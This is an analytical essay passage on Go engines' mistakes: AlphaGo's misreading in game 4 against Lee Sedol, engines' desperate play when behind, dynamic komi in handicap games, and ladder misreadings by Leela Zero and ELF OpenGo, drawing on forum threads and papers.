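Uberdude suggested that the low prior could still have hurt AlphaGo indirectly. AlphaGo keeps the part of its search tree that follows from the moves actually played, so it starts its turn with a lot of earlier analysis when the opponent makes an expected move. After the wedge, it had almost none. A human player usually stops to think after a surprising move, but AlphaGo spent its usual minute or so on move 79, according to a chart of its thinking times that the user yoyoma posted in the same thread.

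Yoyoma doubted that more thinking time would have helped AlphaGo. Its estimate of its winning chances did not fall until move 87, which suggested that the problem was too many moves ahead for the search to find at move 79. Leela Zero still chose AlphaGo's replies after a million simulations, which is consistent with this explanation, although it was a different network with its own blind spots.

The chart also shows that AlphaGo took longer than usual over move 87. Silver and colleagues describe a rule that may explain this, under which the program extended its search when the most visited move was not the one with the highest average value. At move 79 the two were presumably the same, so the rule did not extend the search. The rule can miss errors in this way because a mistaken search can still favour the same move on both measures.

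Robert Jasiek, another participant, blamed AlphaGo's design, arguing that it lost because it did not verify its move by reading, the players' word for working out a sequence in advance. He said reading requires following every serious option until the fight is settled, while MCTS only samples and leaves arbitrary gaps. Uberdude replied that by this definition humans don't read either. Jasiek is right about the gaps, and a separate program that checked whether stones could be captured might have found L10, but An, a professional who reads in the ordinary human way, also missed it.

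Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, discussed the mistake in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. The forum user yoyoma transcribed his slide in wineandgolover's thread *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. The slide listed two possible causes, each with a question mark. One was the horizon effect, in which "the answer is too deep in the tree". The other was a weakness in the value network, due to too few similar positions in its training set.

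The two causes can operate together. A search can follow a line only so far, and the engine then relies on its evaluation of the last position to account for everything beyond it. A deep answer does no damage if the value network recognises the danger where the search stops, and a poor value network does less damage if the search gets past the confusing stage to positions that the network evaluates well. After the wedge, AlphaGo seems to have had neither advantage. On the line that the game followed, the network's estimate became realistic eight moves late, and a search from move 79 would have had to concentrate on that line to benefit. Some of the drop at move 87 may also reflect further mistakes by AlphaGo along the way.

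AlphaGo's rollouts were meant to provide a second evaluation of a position, but their fast policy picked moves mostly from small local patterns. This made them poorly suited to evaluating a fight that professionals found hard to read.

The shortage of similar positions may have the same cause as the low prior. If AlphaGo rarely considered moves like the wedge, they rarely appeared in the self-play games used to train its value network, so the training data included few of the positions that follow them. For the earlier version, DeepMind had tried to add variety by playing one completely random legal move in each training game and training the network on the position immediately after it. But most random moves in Go are pointless, so this would have produced far more positions with a wasted stone than with a brilliant one.

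David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, gave a similar account after the game. He said that because the program improves through self-play, it is hard to know where the holes in its knowledge are, and a strong player might push it into one. The news site beSUCCESS quotes him as adding that "it’s hard to find weaknesses from internal evaluations alone". Testing the program against other versions of itself can miss a weakness, because an opponent with the same blind spot will not play the move that exposes it. According to NPR, DeepMind's programmers also told reporters that they were not good enough at Go to probe AlphaGo's weaknesses themselves.

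Huang announced in Leiden that the latest version had fixed the problem and now answered move 78 correctly. Yoyoma's impression from the talk was that the team had mostly just kept training it. This is close to an ideal removal test, and it points to a capability gap. However, the evidence is only a slide and a viewer's impression, and it concerns a single position that the team had every reason to check. Someone in the audience asked how many more holes of this kind AlphaGo's network contained, which a correct answer to move 78 could not show.

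DeepMind has added little since. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, presents move 37 as the "creative spark" behind later work in science and does not discuss game 4. Huang's two question marks remain the most specific diagnosis from anyone on the team.

### A misreading that AlphaGo survived

AlphaGo made another apparent blunder two days later, in game 5, but still won. Colours would normally have been assigned by chance, but Lee had asked to play Black because he had already won with White and wanted to show that he could win with either.

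The best record of this game is a commentary by Fan Hui, AlphaGo's opponent in 2015. DeepMind published it in September 2016 with commentaries on the other games (Garlock, 2016, *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*). The commentaries include AlphaGo's estimates during play. Fan (2016), in *Game 5*, describes a fight in which a group of AlphaGo's stones was close to escaping. Escape would have decided the game immediately, and many commentators had already found a way to do it. AlphaGo instead exchanged move 58 for Black's move 59, and the group died.

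Redmond instead dated this mistake to move 48 and compared it with the error in game 4, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). He thought AlphaGo lost only about five points from it. Fan checked the program's data and found that AlphaGo "was not confused the way it had been in game 4". Its estimated chance of winning had barely changed when the stones died.

An unchanged estimate can mean that the engine lost nothing, or that it had already overlooked an opportunity. Fan's commentary partly supports both explanations. The dead stones still had some use, because they made a follow-up at the bottom of the board work that would otherwise have failed, and AlphaGo played it at move 60. But Fan also thought that AlphaGo may have missed a chance to finish the game. If its networks had never evaluated the group as able to escape, the group's death would not have lowered the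 estimate.

The rest of the game confirmed the estimate, which was 56% after move 26, passed 70% by move 68 and reached 92% at move 144. In game 4 the estimate had been just as steady for eight moves but was badly wrong, so steadiness is poor evidence that an engine's estimate is right.

Indifference to the margin does not explain the exchange at move 58, although it resembles a slack move in that AlphaGo lost points and still won. The game was still open, and saving the group would have raised AlphaGo's chances considerably. A perfect player could have played the exchange if White was winning afterwards. But for an engine that can only estimate its chances, giving up a nearly decisive advantage in an open game is a misreading, and therefore a capability gap, even though AlphaGo won. Lee resigned after 280 moves, when he was about 2.5 points behind and only the smallest endgame moves remained.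 A more serious misreading might have lost AlphaGo this game too, although its habit of giving up points late makes the final margin an unreliable measure of how close the game was.

### Whether playing for points would have helped at move 79

AlphaGo's indifference to the margin cannot explain its reply to the wedge. A 70% estimate is far from the flat end of the curve that relates the chance of winning to the lead. If the lead was ten points, the curve gives 70% when β is about 0.085, a low value because much could still change with more than half the game left. Each point is then worth about 1.8 percentage points, and a drop in the lead from ten points to five lowers the chance of winning from 70% to 60%. The search can easily detect differences of that size, so maximising the chance of winning strongly favoured the reply at move 79 that kept more points in the centre.

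It failed to identify that reply, and an engine that maximised its expected score would have faced the same difficulty. To choose between K10 and L10, such an engine has to predict the final score after each move, and both predictions depend on whether White's centre stones can escape. If it misjudges this, it will overestimate its score after K10, just as AlphaGo overestimated its winning chances.

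The objective may have influenced the previous move, move 77. According to a participant in apetresc's thread, Redmond saw it as AlphaGo's attempt to simplify the game, and the participant described the result as a "percentage play" that failed. An engine that trades points for safety might well simplify when ahead, and here simplifying allowed the wedge. But if Black could answer the wedge at L10, move 77 did not give away the win.

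Bill Spight argued that extra points serve as insurance in general, and they might have done so here. The British Go Association describes the game as close after Lee had broken up AlphaGo's centre, so a few more points could have mattered. However, no commentator reported that AlphaGo had given up points before move 78, and at an estimated 70% chance of winning, its objective still rewarded it for keeping them, so an engine that played for the margin would have had few extra points to gain.

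Training on the score might have helped in a different way, by improving the value network. KataGo's training on the final owner of each point would have shown directly that White's stones in the centre survived, whereas AlphaGo's network learned only that Black had lost. That may partly explain why KataGo handles the position well, but KataGo also had a better network design and years of other improvements. Predicting the score is also not the same as playing for it, and by Huang's account, AlphaGo learned the right answer to move 78 without doing either.

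## Desperate moves when behind

AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning game 4 fell at move 87, and it played 47 moves from then until it resigned. Several of them looked like beginner's errors. Go players had seen similar play from earlier engines in losing positions.

### AlphaGo's moves after the estimate fell

Yoon (2016) reports in *Lee Se-dol shows AlphaGo beatable* that commentators found AlphaGo's move 87, on the right side of the board, "difficult to understand". Song Tae-gon (9 dan) said that AlphaGo was giving up its own territory while letting Lee expand his, and that this could be the start of its "self-destruction". AlphaGo later played in the bottom left corner, probably with move 97, when its territory in the centre needed reinforcing. David Ormerod of the website Go Game Guru considered moves 87 to 101 typical of the mistakes that Monte Carlo programs make.

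Four of these moves (87, 89, 93 and 101) extended a trapped group. Lee's move 86 had left four black stones with only one empty point next to them, and AlphaGo extended them along the ninth row, at Q9, R9, S9 and T9, to the edge of the board. Lee captured another black stone at P8 in the meantime, and at move 176 he captured all eight stones of the group. One participant in an online discussion thought that T9 was simply bad and that a move at J10, in the centre, would have made more sense as a gamble.

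The same person complained that AlphaGo destroyed its own ko threats. Players save these forcing moves for ko fights, so making one when there is no ko usually wastes it. AlphaGo's move 175, at P14, threatened to capture five white stones. Lee answered by capturing the group of eight, which also gave his five stones another empty point. AlphaGo filled that point with move 177, at O11, and Lee captured the new stone too. AlphaGo resigned after Lee's move 180.

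The game may still have been open when the strange moves began. An Younggil identified AlphaGo's move 105 as the final losing move, although Lee had taken the lead by move 92. Yoon reports that AlphaGo's play later returned to normal, but Lee protected his lead with safe moves. Song thought a human would find such a recovery hard under that pressure. AlphaGo reportedly resigned in this match when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, compared with 10% for the version that played Fan Hui. If so, its estimate probably stayed above 20% for much of this time, and bad moves could still waste a real chance of winning.

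Lee was also short of time. In *Lee Sedol wins game 4, humanity may not yet be complete toast* (Smith, 2016), a post to a mathematics mailing list, Warren D. Smith estimated that Lee led by perhaps two to five points. Lee had used his two hours and two of his three overtime periods, so he had to play every move within a minute, while AlphaGo had used only about an hour. Smith argued that a top human would have complicated the game and given Lee problems he could not solve in a minute. AlphaGo instead played forcing moves with obvious answers, which made Lee's task easier.

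### Playing for a blunder

The usual explanation is that an engine that maximizes its chance of winning will gamble once every sound move loses. Hall's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* quotes Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University, who called AlphaGo "dreadfully impatient". Gu argued that when all reasonable moves have a low chance of winning, AlphaGo chooses moves that reverse the game unless the opponent replies at exactly the right point.

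The objective adds no penalty for such gambles when they fail, because turning a 3-point loss into a 30-point loss still scores −1. In the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?* (Uberdude, 2016), Mike Novack defended even very silly moves on these grounds. He wrote that if resigning is the only alternative, a move with a 0.01% chance of winning is better, except that it annoys the opponent.

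But engines also played this way when they were only a little behind. Another participant, the 5-dan amateur macelee, had played several games against Crazy Stone, an older Monte Carlo engine. When he built a comfortable lead of a few points, the program entered what he called a "crazy mode". It ignored his forcing moves, added stones to dead groups, and lost by more than 100 points.

Wu attributed this to mistakes in an engine's simulated games, or rollouts. He compared the rollouts of the strongest programs to a weak club player moving as fast as possible and occasionally clicking on the wrong point. Strong human players sometimes overlook a subtle threat, but almost never an obvious one. Obvious mistakes are much more common in rollouts. An engine that needs its opponent to make a mistake to win therefore overestimates the chance of an extreme one and plays a threat that is trivial to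 refute.

A small calculation shows how little error this requires. Suppose a sound move wins with probability *s*. A threat wins outright if the opponent fails to answer it, which happens with probability ε. If the opponent does answer, the engine's chance is *t*, slightly less than *s*, because playing the threat has cost it something. The engine will prefer the threat if

ε + (1 − ε) · t > s

which is the same as ε > (s − t) / (1 − t). The values of *s* and *t* in this table are invented.

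| Chance after the sound move (*s*) | Chance after an answered threat (*t*) | Blunder rate above which the threat is better |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 37% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 18% | 2.4% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

If the simulated opponent blunders 3% of the time, the engine plays the threat in every row but the first. Against a professional who would miss the correct reply once in 100,000 games, it should play the sound move in all four rows. Both cases use the same objective, so the difference comes from the engine's model of its opponent.

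Wu distinguished three situations by how far behind the engine is. When its rollout win rate is 40–50%, it usually keeps the game complicated reasonably well. At about 30–45%, where he put the real chance of winning at perhaps 5–20%, it often wastes that chance on easily answered threats. Below 30%, the real chance approaches zero, and he agreed with Novack that nobody can fault the engine for trying anything. The ranges overlap because they are approximate and vary between programs. If An and Smith were right about game 4, AlphaGo began its strange moves in the middle range, where better moves could still have helped it.

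### Whether AlphaGo's search expected the blunder

Critics objected that this explanation does not fit AlphaGo well, because its search uses AlphaGo's own networks to choose the opponent's replies, and those networks should rarely miss an obvious capture. The participant who complained about the ko threats argued that P14 and O11 could not have improved AlphaGo's chances even against itself.

The selection rule can be used to estimate roughly how often the search would try a wrong reply to a threat. Suppose the wrong replies share 10% of the prior probability, and each is worse for the opponent by 1 on the scale from −1 to +1. With the exploration constant of 5 from the Fan Hui version, they receive a combined total of at most about 0.5 × √N of the N visits. This is 1.6% of the visits after 1,000 simulations of the position, 0.5% after 10,000 and 0.16% after 100,000. AlphaGo averages over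 all visits, so the wrong replies make a threat look slightly better than it is, but the effect is too small to matter in the first two rows of the table.

The rollouts have little effect on this. Once a threat and its answer are in the search tree, the rollouts start from the position after the answer, so the simulated opponent can no longer miss it. If anything, a threat is worth more in the rollouts before AlphaGo plays it, because the simulated opponent may still fail to answer it.

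The critics therefore have a good argument against the simplest version of the explanation. But the blunder rate needed to justify a threat also depends on how much the threat loses when the opponent answers correctly, *s* − *t*. If AlphaGo's networks placed almost no value on keeping a ko threat, an error of 0.2% in the average could be enough to make it play P14. AlphaGo could then have chosen the move because it underestimated what it would lose if Lee saw the capture of eight stones, even if it didn't predict that he would miss it.

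Indifference alone also poorly explains moves such as T9. An indifferent AlphaGo would have followed its priors and played more ordinary moves, because strong humans do not usually keep extending a trapped group. Something in the search probably made the strange moves look better.

### Pushing bad news beyond the horizon

Aja Huang listed the horizon effect as a possible cause of the mistake at move 79, and it could also explain moves in a losing position. Hans Berliner, a computer chess researcher, named the effect in 1973. In one form of it, a program plays diversions that only delay an unavoidable loss. For example, if a chess program searches six moves ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth, it may sacrifice a rook to delay the loss until the eighth. The loss of the queen is then beyond its search depth, so the program rates the sacrifice as an improvement, although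 it will now lose both pieces.

MCTS has no fixed depth, but each simulation still stops at some position and evaluates it. A forcing move and its answer add two moves to every line that follows. With the same number of simulations, fewer lines then reach the point where the loss is obvious, so the result depends more on how the value network evaluates earlier positions. If the network overestimates the losing player's chances in those positions, the forcing move raises the average even when the simulated opponent always answers correctly.

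AlphaGo's extensions from Q9 to T9 fit this pattern. Each one postponed the capture of the group, and Go programs had long had trouble with stones that are certain to die but take many moves to capture. The horizon effect could also explain the wasted ko threats. Playing a threat delays the bad outcome, but using it up matters only if a ko arises later, possibly beyond the end of the search.

However, by move 87 the value network's estimates already showed AlphaGo in trouble without a deep search, so forcing moves could hardly have hidden the state of the whole game. They could have hidden the fate of one group, if the network gave those stones some chance of surviving. Deciding between this explanation and the blunder explanation would require AlphaGo's search records, which DeepMind has not published. They would show whether its estimates for the strange moves rose because Lee's simulated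 replies were wrong or because the positions after correct replies were rated too highly.

### Handicap games

In a handicap game, the stronger engine plays White and starts in a losing position. The online reference *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations* gives the estimates below for the usual handicaps, with a komi of 0.5.

| Handicap | Black's lead in points | White's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
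| None | 4.8 | 23.7% |
| 2 stones | 18.4 | 1.8% |
| 3 stones | 32.1 | 0.4% |
| 4 stones | 47.3 | 0.1% |
| 5 stones | 59.9 | Less than 0.1% |

Reducing White's deficit by almost 13 points, from 59.9 to 47.3, raises its estimated chance of winning by only about a tenth of a percentage point. An engine comparing moves that differ by one or two points would have to detect much smaller changes. For this reason, Morandin and colleagues list poor handicap play among the weaknesses of win-probability engines.

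Petr Baudiš compared how humans and MCTS programs handle these games. A strong human with White usually plays patiently and waits for the weaker player to make mistakes. An MCTS program looks for the move with the highest estimated chance of winning. Baudiš found that this tended to be the move its simulations evaluated least accurately, which the opponent could easily refute, rather than the clever trap one would hope for.

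These estimates are so low because they describe play between two strong engines. If the handicap is right for the two players, White actually wins about half the time. If the estimates accounted for the points Black was likely to lose through mistakes, they would start near 50%, where each point clearly changes White's winning chances. The curve in a handicap game is therefore flat partly because the engine assumes too strong an opponent.

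Baudiš (2011) observes that receiving a handicap is also "in some sense a disadvantage" for a computer facing a strong human. Because it wins almost all its simulations, the program neglects the safety of its groups and enters complicated fights it could avoid, until it has lost its lead.

Neural networks reduced these problems, but engines still had difficulty giving a handicap. *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019) reports that the Korean engine HanDol gave Lee Sedol a handicap in December 2019 and lost the first game. White also received komi, so the effective handicap was smaller than usual. One game is not enough to tell whether HanDol lost because of the low win probability or for some other reason.

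### Dynamic komi

Dynamic komi was an earlier remedy for Monte Carlo engines. The program changes the komi in its simulations, but not in the actual game, so that the simulations come out roughly even. If it is 20 points behind, for example, it may add 15 points to its own simulated score. Rollouts that it would have lost by fewer than 15 points then count as wins, so moves that gain a few points produce noticeably more wins.

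Many programmers were sceptical of dynamic komi because it makes the search optimize for the wrong goal. In *One last rumination on dynamic komi*, a post to the computer Go mailing list, Stefan called this the main objection, since the true goal is to win by half a point. But he noted that programs far ahead or far behind already played almost at random. He proposed searching with the real komi first and, if several moves were statistically tied, searching those moves again with a shifted komi. The program could then use points to break ties without giving up a measurable chance of winning.

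Baudiš tested simpler versions in Pachi, a free program that Baudiš and Gailly (2011), in *Pachi*, presented as state of the art. One version set the adjustment according to the number of handicap stones and reduced it steadily:

adjustment = 7 × handicap stones × (1 − move number / 200)

Playing Black with a six-stone handicap, Pachi gave White 42 imaginary points at the start, 21 at move 100 and none from move 200. The initial 42 points, or 7 per stone, offset only half the handicap, since Baudiš estimated the real value of a handicap stone at about 14 points. Any value from 4 to 14 points per stone worked about equally well.

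A second version adjusted the komi according to the win rate in Pachi's simulations. It moved the komi one point in Pachi's favour when the rate fell below 45% and one point against Pachi when the rate rose above 50%. It repeated this several times while choosing each move. Once a komi adjustment against itself had pushed the rate below 45%, Pachi never used one that large again. It could give itself at most 30 points, and it removed them near the end of the game so that it could recognise a lost position and resign. A third version used the average score of the simulations instead of the win rate.

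Baudiš tested the modified Pachi on a full-sized board in even games against the unmodified version and against GNU Go, a traditional program that does not rely on random simulations.

| Version of Pachi | Opponent | Minutes per game | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | GNU Go | 3.6 | 27.3% ± 3.2 |
| Adjusted by average score | GNU Go | 3.6 | 26.3% ± 2.0 |
| Adjusted by win rate | GNU Go | 3.6 | 29.0% ± 2.6 |
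| Adjusted by average score | Unmodified Pachi | 3.6 | 46.0% ± 2.0 |
| Adjusted by win rate | Unmodified Pachi | 3.6 | 54.2% ± 3.4 |
| Adjusted by win rate | Unmodified Pachi | 10 | 55.6% ± 2.2 |
| Adjusted by win rate | Unmodified Pachi | 20 | 59.4% ± 3.2 |
| Adjusted by win rate | Unmodified Pachi | 30 | 58.3% ± 3.4 |

The version that used the win rate had a clear advantage over unmodified Pachi, especially in longer games, but its improvement against GNU Go was within the margin of error. The version that used the average score was slightly worse than no adjustment. Pachi gave the score about 4% of the weight in each simulation's reward, so even the unmodified program did not optimize win probability alone.

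The benefit was larger in handicap games. When Pachi received one to six stones against GNU Go, both the formula based on handicap stones and the adjustment by win rate clearly helped. When Pachi gave stones to GNU Go on its weakest setting, only the adjustment by win rate helped. Pachi still did not use its own handicap stones especially well. Given the same stones, GNU Go on its weakest setting did better than Pachi against GNU Go's stronger setting, although Baudiš cautioned that games between two versions of one program can be misleading.

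AlphaGo could not easily have adopted dynamic komi. A program can score a finished rollout with any komi, but half of each AlphaGo evaluation came from a value network trained only on games with a komi of 7.5. AlphaGo Zero and Leela Zero do not use rollouts. Dynamic komi became practical for such engines only when their networks were trained to handle different komi values, as SAI's was.

### The objective, the opponent model and the search

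Baudiš's results also help to separate the causes. Pachi's main aim was already to maximize its chance of winning, so if it had searched perfectly and modelled its opponent correctly, no imaginary komi could have increased that chance. The improvement shows that Pachi had been missing chances to win. Dynamic komi changed the target of the search, which would normally suggest a specification effect, but it worked by making differences between moves large enough for a noisy search to detect. Smith noted in the discussion of HanDol that analysing the wrong game does some harm, but that getting almost no information from the right one does too.

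An engine gambles when behind because its objective is to maximize its probability of winning, whatever the margin. Even with perfect search and an accurate model of its opponent, it would risk losing by 50 points for a slightly better chance of winning. Against Lee, such an engine would probably have made the position as complicated as possible while he had only a minute per move. Many human players would also take these risks when behind.

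The engine's model of its opponent determines which gambles it chooses. AlphaGo's search ignored Lee's clock and the mistakes people make under pressure. Novack pointed out that the right decision in a bad position depends on the opponent, since a player should resign some positions against a strong amateur but play on against a beginner, who might still go wrong. Wu described modelling likely human mistakes as an unsolved problem in 2016. Lacking such a model is a capability gap, because an engine without one can play perfectly against perfect opponents but will miss chances against real ones.

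Weak search and evaluation best explain the moves that did not work even as traps, such as the extension at T9 and the wasted ko threats. A larger search would give a smaller share of its visits to absurd replies and follow more forcing sequences to their end. Better policy networks also help. In the thread that Uberdude started, Wu observed that engines that were behind made fewer silly moves once their policy networks had learned to imitate strong players, because those networks rarely suggested such moves. The engines still played only to win, so by the removal test a capability gap caused this part of the behaviour. Wu thought that policy networks and dynamic komi had made the problem much less severe but had not solved it.

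## Ladders that Leela Zero and other engines misread

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo made mistakes in ladders, which beginners can read, whereas AlphaGo lost game 4 in a fight that professionals also found hard to read. The Australian Go Association's *Advanced Ladder tactics* (2023) opens with a proverb that players who don't know ladders don't know Go. Ladders help separate the causes of odd play because a person can usually work out the right answer without a stronger engine.

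### How a ladder works

Stones in *atari* have only one empty point next to them, so the opponent can capture them on the next move. In a ladder, the attacker puts a stone in atari, the defender extends to escape, and the attacker puts the longer group in atari again. They repeat this in a zigzag across the board.

In March 2020 the forum user xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, tested Leela Zero on two positions that show how this works. In both, Black has a stone at F4 with white stones at E4 and F3, and White can start a ladder at G4. (Go coordinates skip the letter I.)

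| Move | Point | Empty points next to Black's group afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| White 1 | G4 | F5 |
| Black 2 | F5 | F6, G5 |
| White 3 | F6 | G5 |
| Black 4 | G5 | G6, H5 |
| White 5 | H5 | G6 |
| Black 6 | G6 | G7, H6 |
| White 7 | G7 | H6 |

The last four moves repeat, each time one point further right and one point higher. In the first position, White already has stones in the upper right corner, and Black's group runs into them. If Black runs all the way, White captures more than 20 stones, so Black should give up the first stone and play elsewhere.

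In the second position, Black has a stone at Q16. On the 42nd move of the sequence, Black plays Q15 and connects to that stone. White would have needed Q16 to renew the atari, and Black's group now has four empty points next to it and escapes. White has played 21 stones that do not touch one another, and Black can attack them two at a time. Players call a stone such as the one at Q16 a ladder breaker. Even from a dozen lines away, it makes what would otherwise be White's best move a serious mistake.

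Beginners can read ladders because each side has only one sensible move at every step. A player follows the diagonal and looks for the first stone in the way. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, John Fairbairn said that most people do less than this and apply a "rule of six". Under this rule, the stones that matter lie in a strip six diagonals wide: the two that the defender's stones follow, one on each side for the attacker's stones, and one more beyond each of those. Uberdude replied that he did not know the rule.

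Ladders are easy for a conventional program too. In the forum thread *Combinatoric ladder* (2019), Wu estimated that a program can solve most of them, including those that cross the whole board, by checking a few hundred to a few thousand positions. The attacker has to give atari on every move, so the program can ignore everything else. Ladders are difficult only for engines that rely on a neural network and a general search.

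### Why these engines find ladders hard

Leela Zero's network consists mainly of convolution layers. Each layer updates every point on the board using the 3 by 3 square around it, so information travels at most one point in any direction per layer. The network has one initial layer followed by blocks of two layers each, so a network with five blocks has 11 layers and one with six has 13. In xela's second position, information about the stone at Q16 has to cross 12 rows to reach G4, which takes 12 layers, one more than a five-block network has. The final layers combine information from the whole board, but they receive only one or two numbers per point.

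A ten-block network has 21 layers, enough to connect any two points on the board, since opposite corners are 18 rows apart. But it also has to learn what information to pass along. A forum user called moha described one rule that would work, in which the network finds the nearest stone along one diagonal and compares it with the nearest stone along the next. Computing this takes several layers working together. In MikeKyle's thread, moha guessed that such a rule was close to the limit of what training could discover.

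If the network cannot evaluate a ladder from the position alone, the search has to play it out. Each simulation adds about one new position to the tree, so following a 42-move ladder takes at least 42 simulations. In a post about ELF OpenGo, Facebook AI (2019) pointed out that a search which picks moves by probability is unlikely to pick every correct move in a long sequence. If it picked each correct move independently with 95% probability, it would complete all 42 moves only 12% of the time, and with 90% probability, about 1% of the time.

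That calculation is too pessimistic, because MCTS uses its earlier results to keep returning to moves that do well. But in a broken ladder, the defender's moves look bad until the group reaches the breaker. If the value network rates the half-finished ladder as lost for the defender, the search abandons the line before finding the escape.

MCTS also has to solve the same ladder again in every variation where it could occur, whereas a person reads it once and remembers the result until someone plays a stone that might change it. A ladder that begins ten moves into a variation may receive only a few visits, so an engine that reads a ladder correctly on the actual board can still misread it when planning ahead.

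Self-play may fail to correct these mistakes. In January 2018 Bill Spight suggested "mutual blindness" as an explanation in *Leela Zero Stuck*, a discussion started by Uberdude. If neither copy of the engine can predict whether a ladder works, neither plays it out, so neither learns the answer. Moha had expected the engine to learn that ladders were risky and to avoid them. Another user, kwhyte, thought it would first learn to play as if ladders work, because running from a ladder that works loses more than chasing stones in one that fails.

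If kwhyte was right, the defender learns not to run, so the attacker can start broken ladders without being punished. Leela Zero seems to have developed this habit. Uberdude recalled in xela's thread that Leela Zero's networks from around number 157 tended to treat ladders as working, while ELF's tended to treat them as failing. Either bias can persist in self-play because both players share it.

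### From AlphaGo's ladder inputs to Leela Zero

The first AlphaGo used a conventional search to read ladders, so its networks did not have to learn to do so. The results formed two of the 48 maps of the board that made up the policy network's input. One marked moves that would capture stones in a ladder, and the other marked moves that would escape one. Silver and colleagues describe this as "one simple tactical feature". AlphaGo Master used the same inputs.

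AlphaGo Zero had no hand-coded ladder features, because DeepMind wanted to show that a program could reach superhuman strength with no knowledge of Go beyond the rules. During training it learned standard corner sequences, capturing races, ko fights and endgame play. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it learned ladders only "much later in training".

Leela Zero copied this design but was trained with much less computing power. In Uberdude's thread, a report from January 2018 describes Leela Zero having trouble with ladders against a human on an online server. Another player, chut, wrote in MikeKyle's thread that it was very easy to lead Leela Zero into a bad ladder with a common corner invasion.

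Ladder misreadings became less frequent but did not disappear. xela, in *Interesting ladder position accidentally found by Uberdude*, quotes Uberdude on a fast game in which network 195 misjudged a ladder, the first time in a long while that he had seen Leela Zero do so. The engine averaged about 3,000 simulations per move but needed 11,000 to evaluate this ladder as bad. A longer search would have prevented the mistake without a change to the reward.

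### ELF OpenGo's 100 ladders

In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured how well a network handled ladders as it trained. They collected 100 games containing ladders from an online server for Go programs, where an early version of ELF OpenGo had played. From each game they took the position where the ladder decision mattered most and used all eight of its rotations and reflections. They recorded how often successive networks from a new training run chose the wrong move.

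The network's error rate on ladders usually fell while the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) stayed constant, but rose temporarily when the team reduced the learning rate. The network still made mistakes late in a run that produced about 20 million self-play games. Increasing the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

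Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right "inductive bias" for ladders, meaning that their structure does not favour learning the general rule, so they would have to memorise particular situations. Facebook AI thought that each extra length of ladder probably required extra training. Neither source reports an experiment that distinguishes memorisation from an imperfectly learned rule.

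The 100 positions were also deliberately difficult, so the error rate on them does not indicate how often ELF OpenGo misread ladders in ordinary games. An early version beat four leading professionals 20–0, using about 80,000 simulations per move. In some of those games its estimated chance of winning dropped suddenly, and Tian and colleagues attribute such drops to weaknesses such as ladders. The professionals gained an advantage but could not keep it. An engine could therefore have a serious weakness in ladders and still be superhuman overall.

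### Seven Leela Zero networks on the same two positions

Xela gave seven Leela Zero networks 2,000 simulations each to decide whether White should start the ladder at G4. White should start it in the first position but not in the second. The priors in the table come from the policy part of each network, before any search.

| Network | Blocks | Prior for G4 when the ladder works | Prior for G4 when it is broken | Simulations of G4 when it is broken | Starts the broken ladder? |
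|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | No |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | No |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | No |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | Yes |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | Yes |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | Yes |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | No |

For the first six networks, the prior for G4 hardly depends on whether the ladder works. The 15-block and 20-block networks even give the move a slightly higher prior when it is a mistake. Only the 40-block network clearly distinguishes the two positions without search.

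Three of the small networks nevertheless avoided the broken ladder. Network 45 did so only because it chose C3 in both positions, which meant it also missed the ladder that works. When xela ran it for a million simulations in that position, almost 968,000 went to C3 and fewer than 14,000 to G4. Network 45 had trained on about 1.5 million self-play games and could challenge strong amateurs. Networks 57 and 91 chose the right move in both positions. In the broken ladder, network 57 rated C3 above G4 after a little over 500 simulations.

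The medium-sized networks did worse because their policies had become more selective before they could detect a breaker. Network 116 gave Black's escape at F5 a prior of only 6%, and the search ran 34 simulations of it. The search followed the ladder part of the way, reached a position that the network rated 79% for White, and stopped exploring that line. The network predicted that Black would play in another corner instead of running. This matches kwhyte's prediction that the defender would learn to give up and leave the attacker's mistake unpunished.

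The value estimates could also be badly wrong. In the ladder that works, network 91 reached a position in which White could capture 22 stones immediately, but it gave Black a 69% chance of winning. After the capture, it gave White 100%.

Xela asked whether a bigger network alone had solved the problem. The 40-block network's result supports this, but that network had also trained for longer, and two positions are a small test. Uberdude suggested that the network might have memorised that a black stone in the upper right is good for Black. He proposed moving the stone one point at a time to see whether the network detected exactly when the stone stopped being a ladder breaker.

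A participant called ez4u then found a failure in a later network, number 266. In the position where the ladder works, White plays G4 and Black answers at P15, on the path of the ladder. This move helps Black in the upper right and makes the escape at F5 work. White needs to deal with the ladder, but Leela Zero chose a local reply at Q14, having tried Black's escape only three times in 1.3 million simulations. When ez4u played the escape on the board, Leela Zero detected the problem within 2,000 simulations. KataGo, with a smaller 15-block network, handled the same situation in 252 simulations.

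The 40-block design helped the engine judge existing ladders better, but it still didn't fully handle threats to create or break them. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, Mike Novack noted that humans also learn these skills at different stages. A beginner can tell whether a ladder works, but only much later learns that a possible ladder turns distant moves into threats. An engine that learns only from self-play has to learn both skills together.

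### The components behind Leela Zero's judgement

In *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), Haoxing Du and colleagues examined Leela Zero's internal workings to find out how it recognises ladder breakers. They studied the strongest 40-block network and tested it without search. They chose Leela Zero over KataGo because KataGo receives the outcome of the ladder as an input, which would have left little to discover.

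The experiment used 50 generated pairs of boards. Both boards in a pair contained the same unfinished ladder with the attacker to move, but only one had a breaker. The ladder's location and length and the breaker's position varied. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one (mean log probabilities of −0.925 and −3.375).

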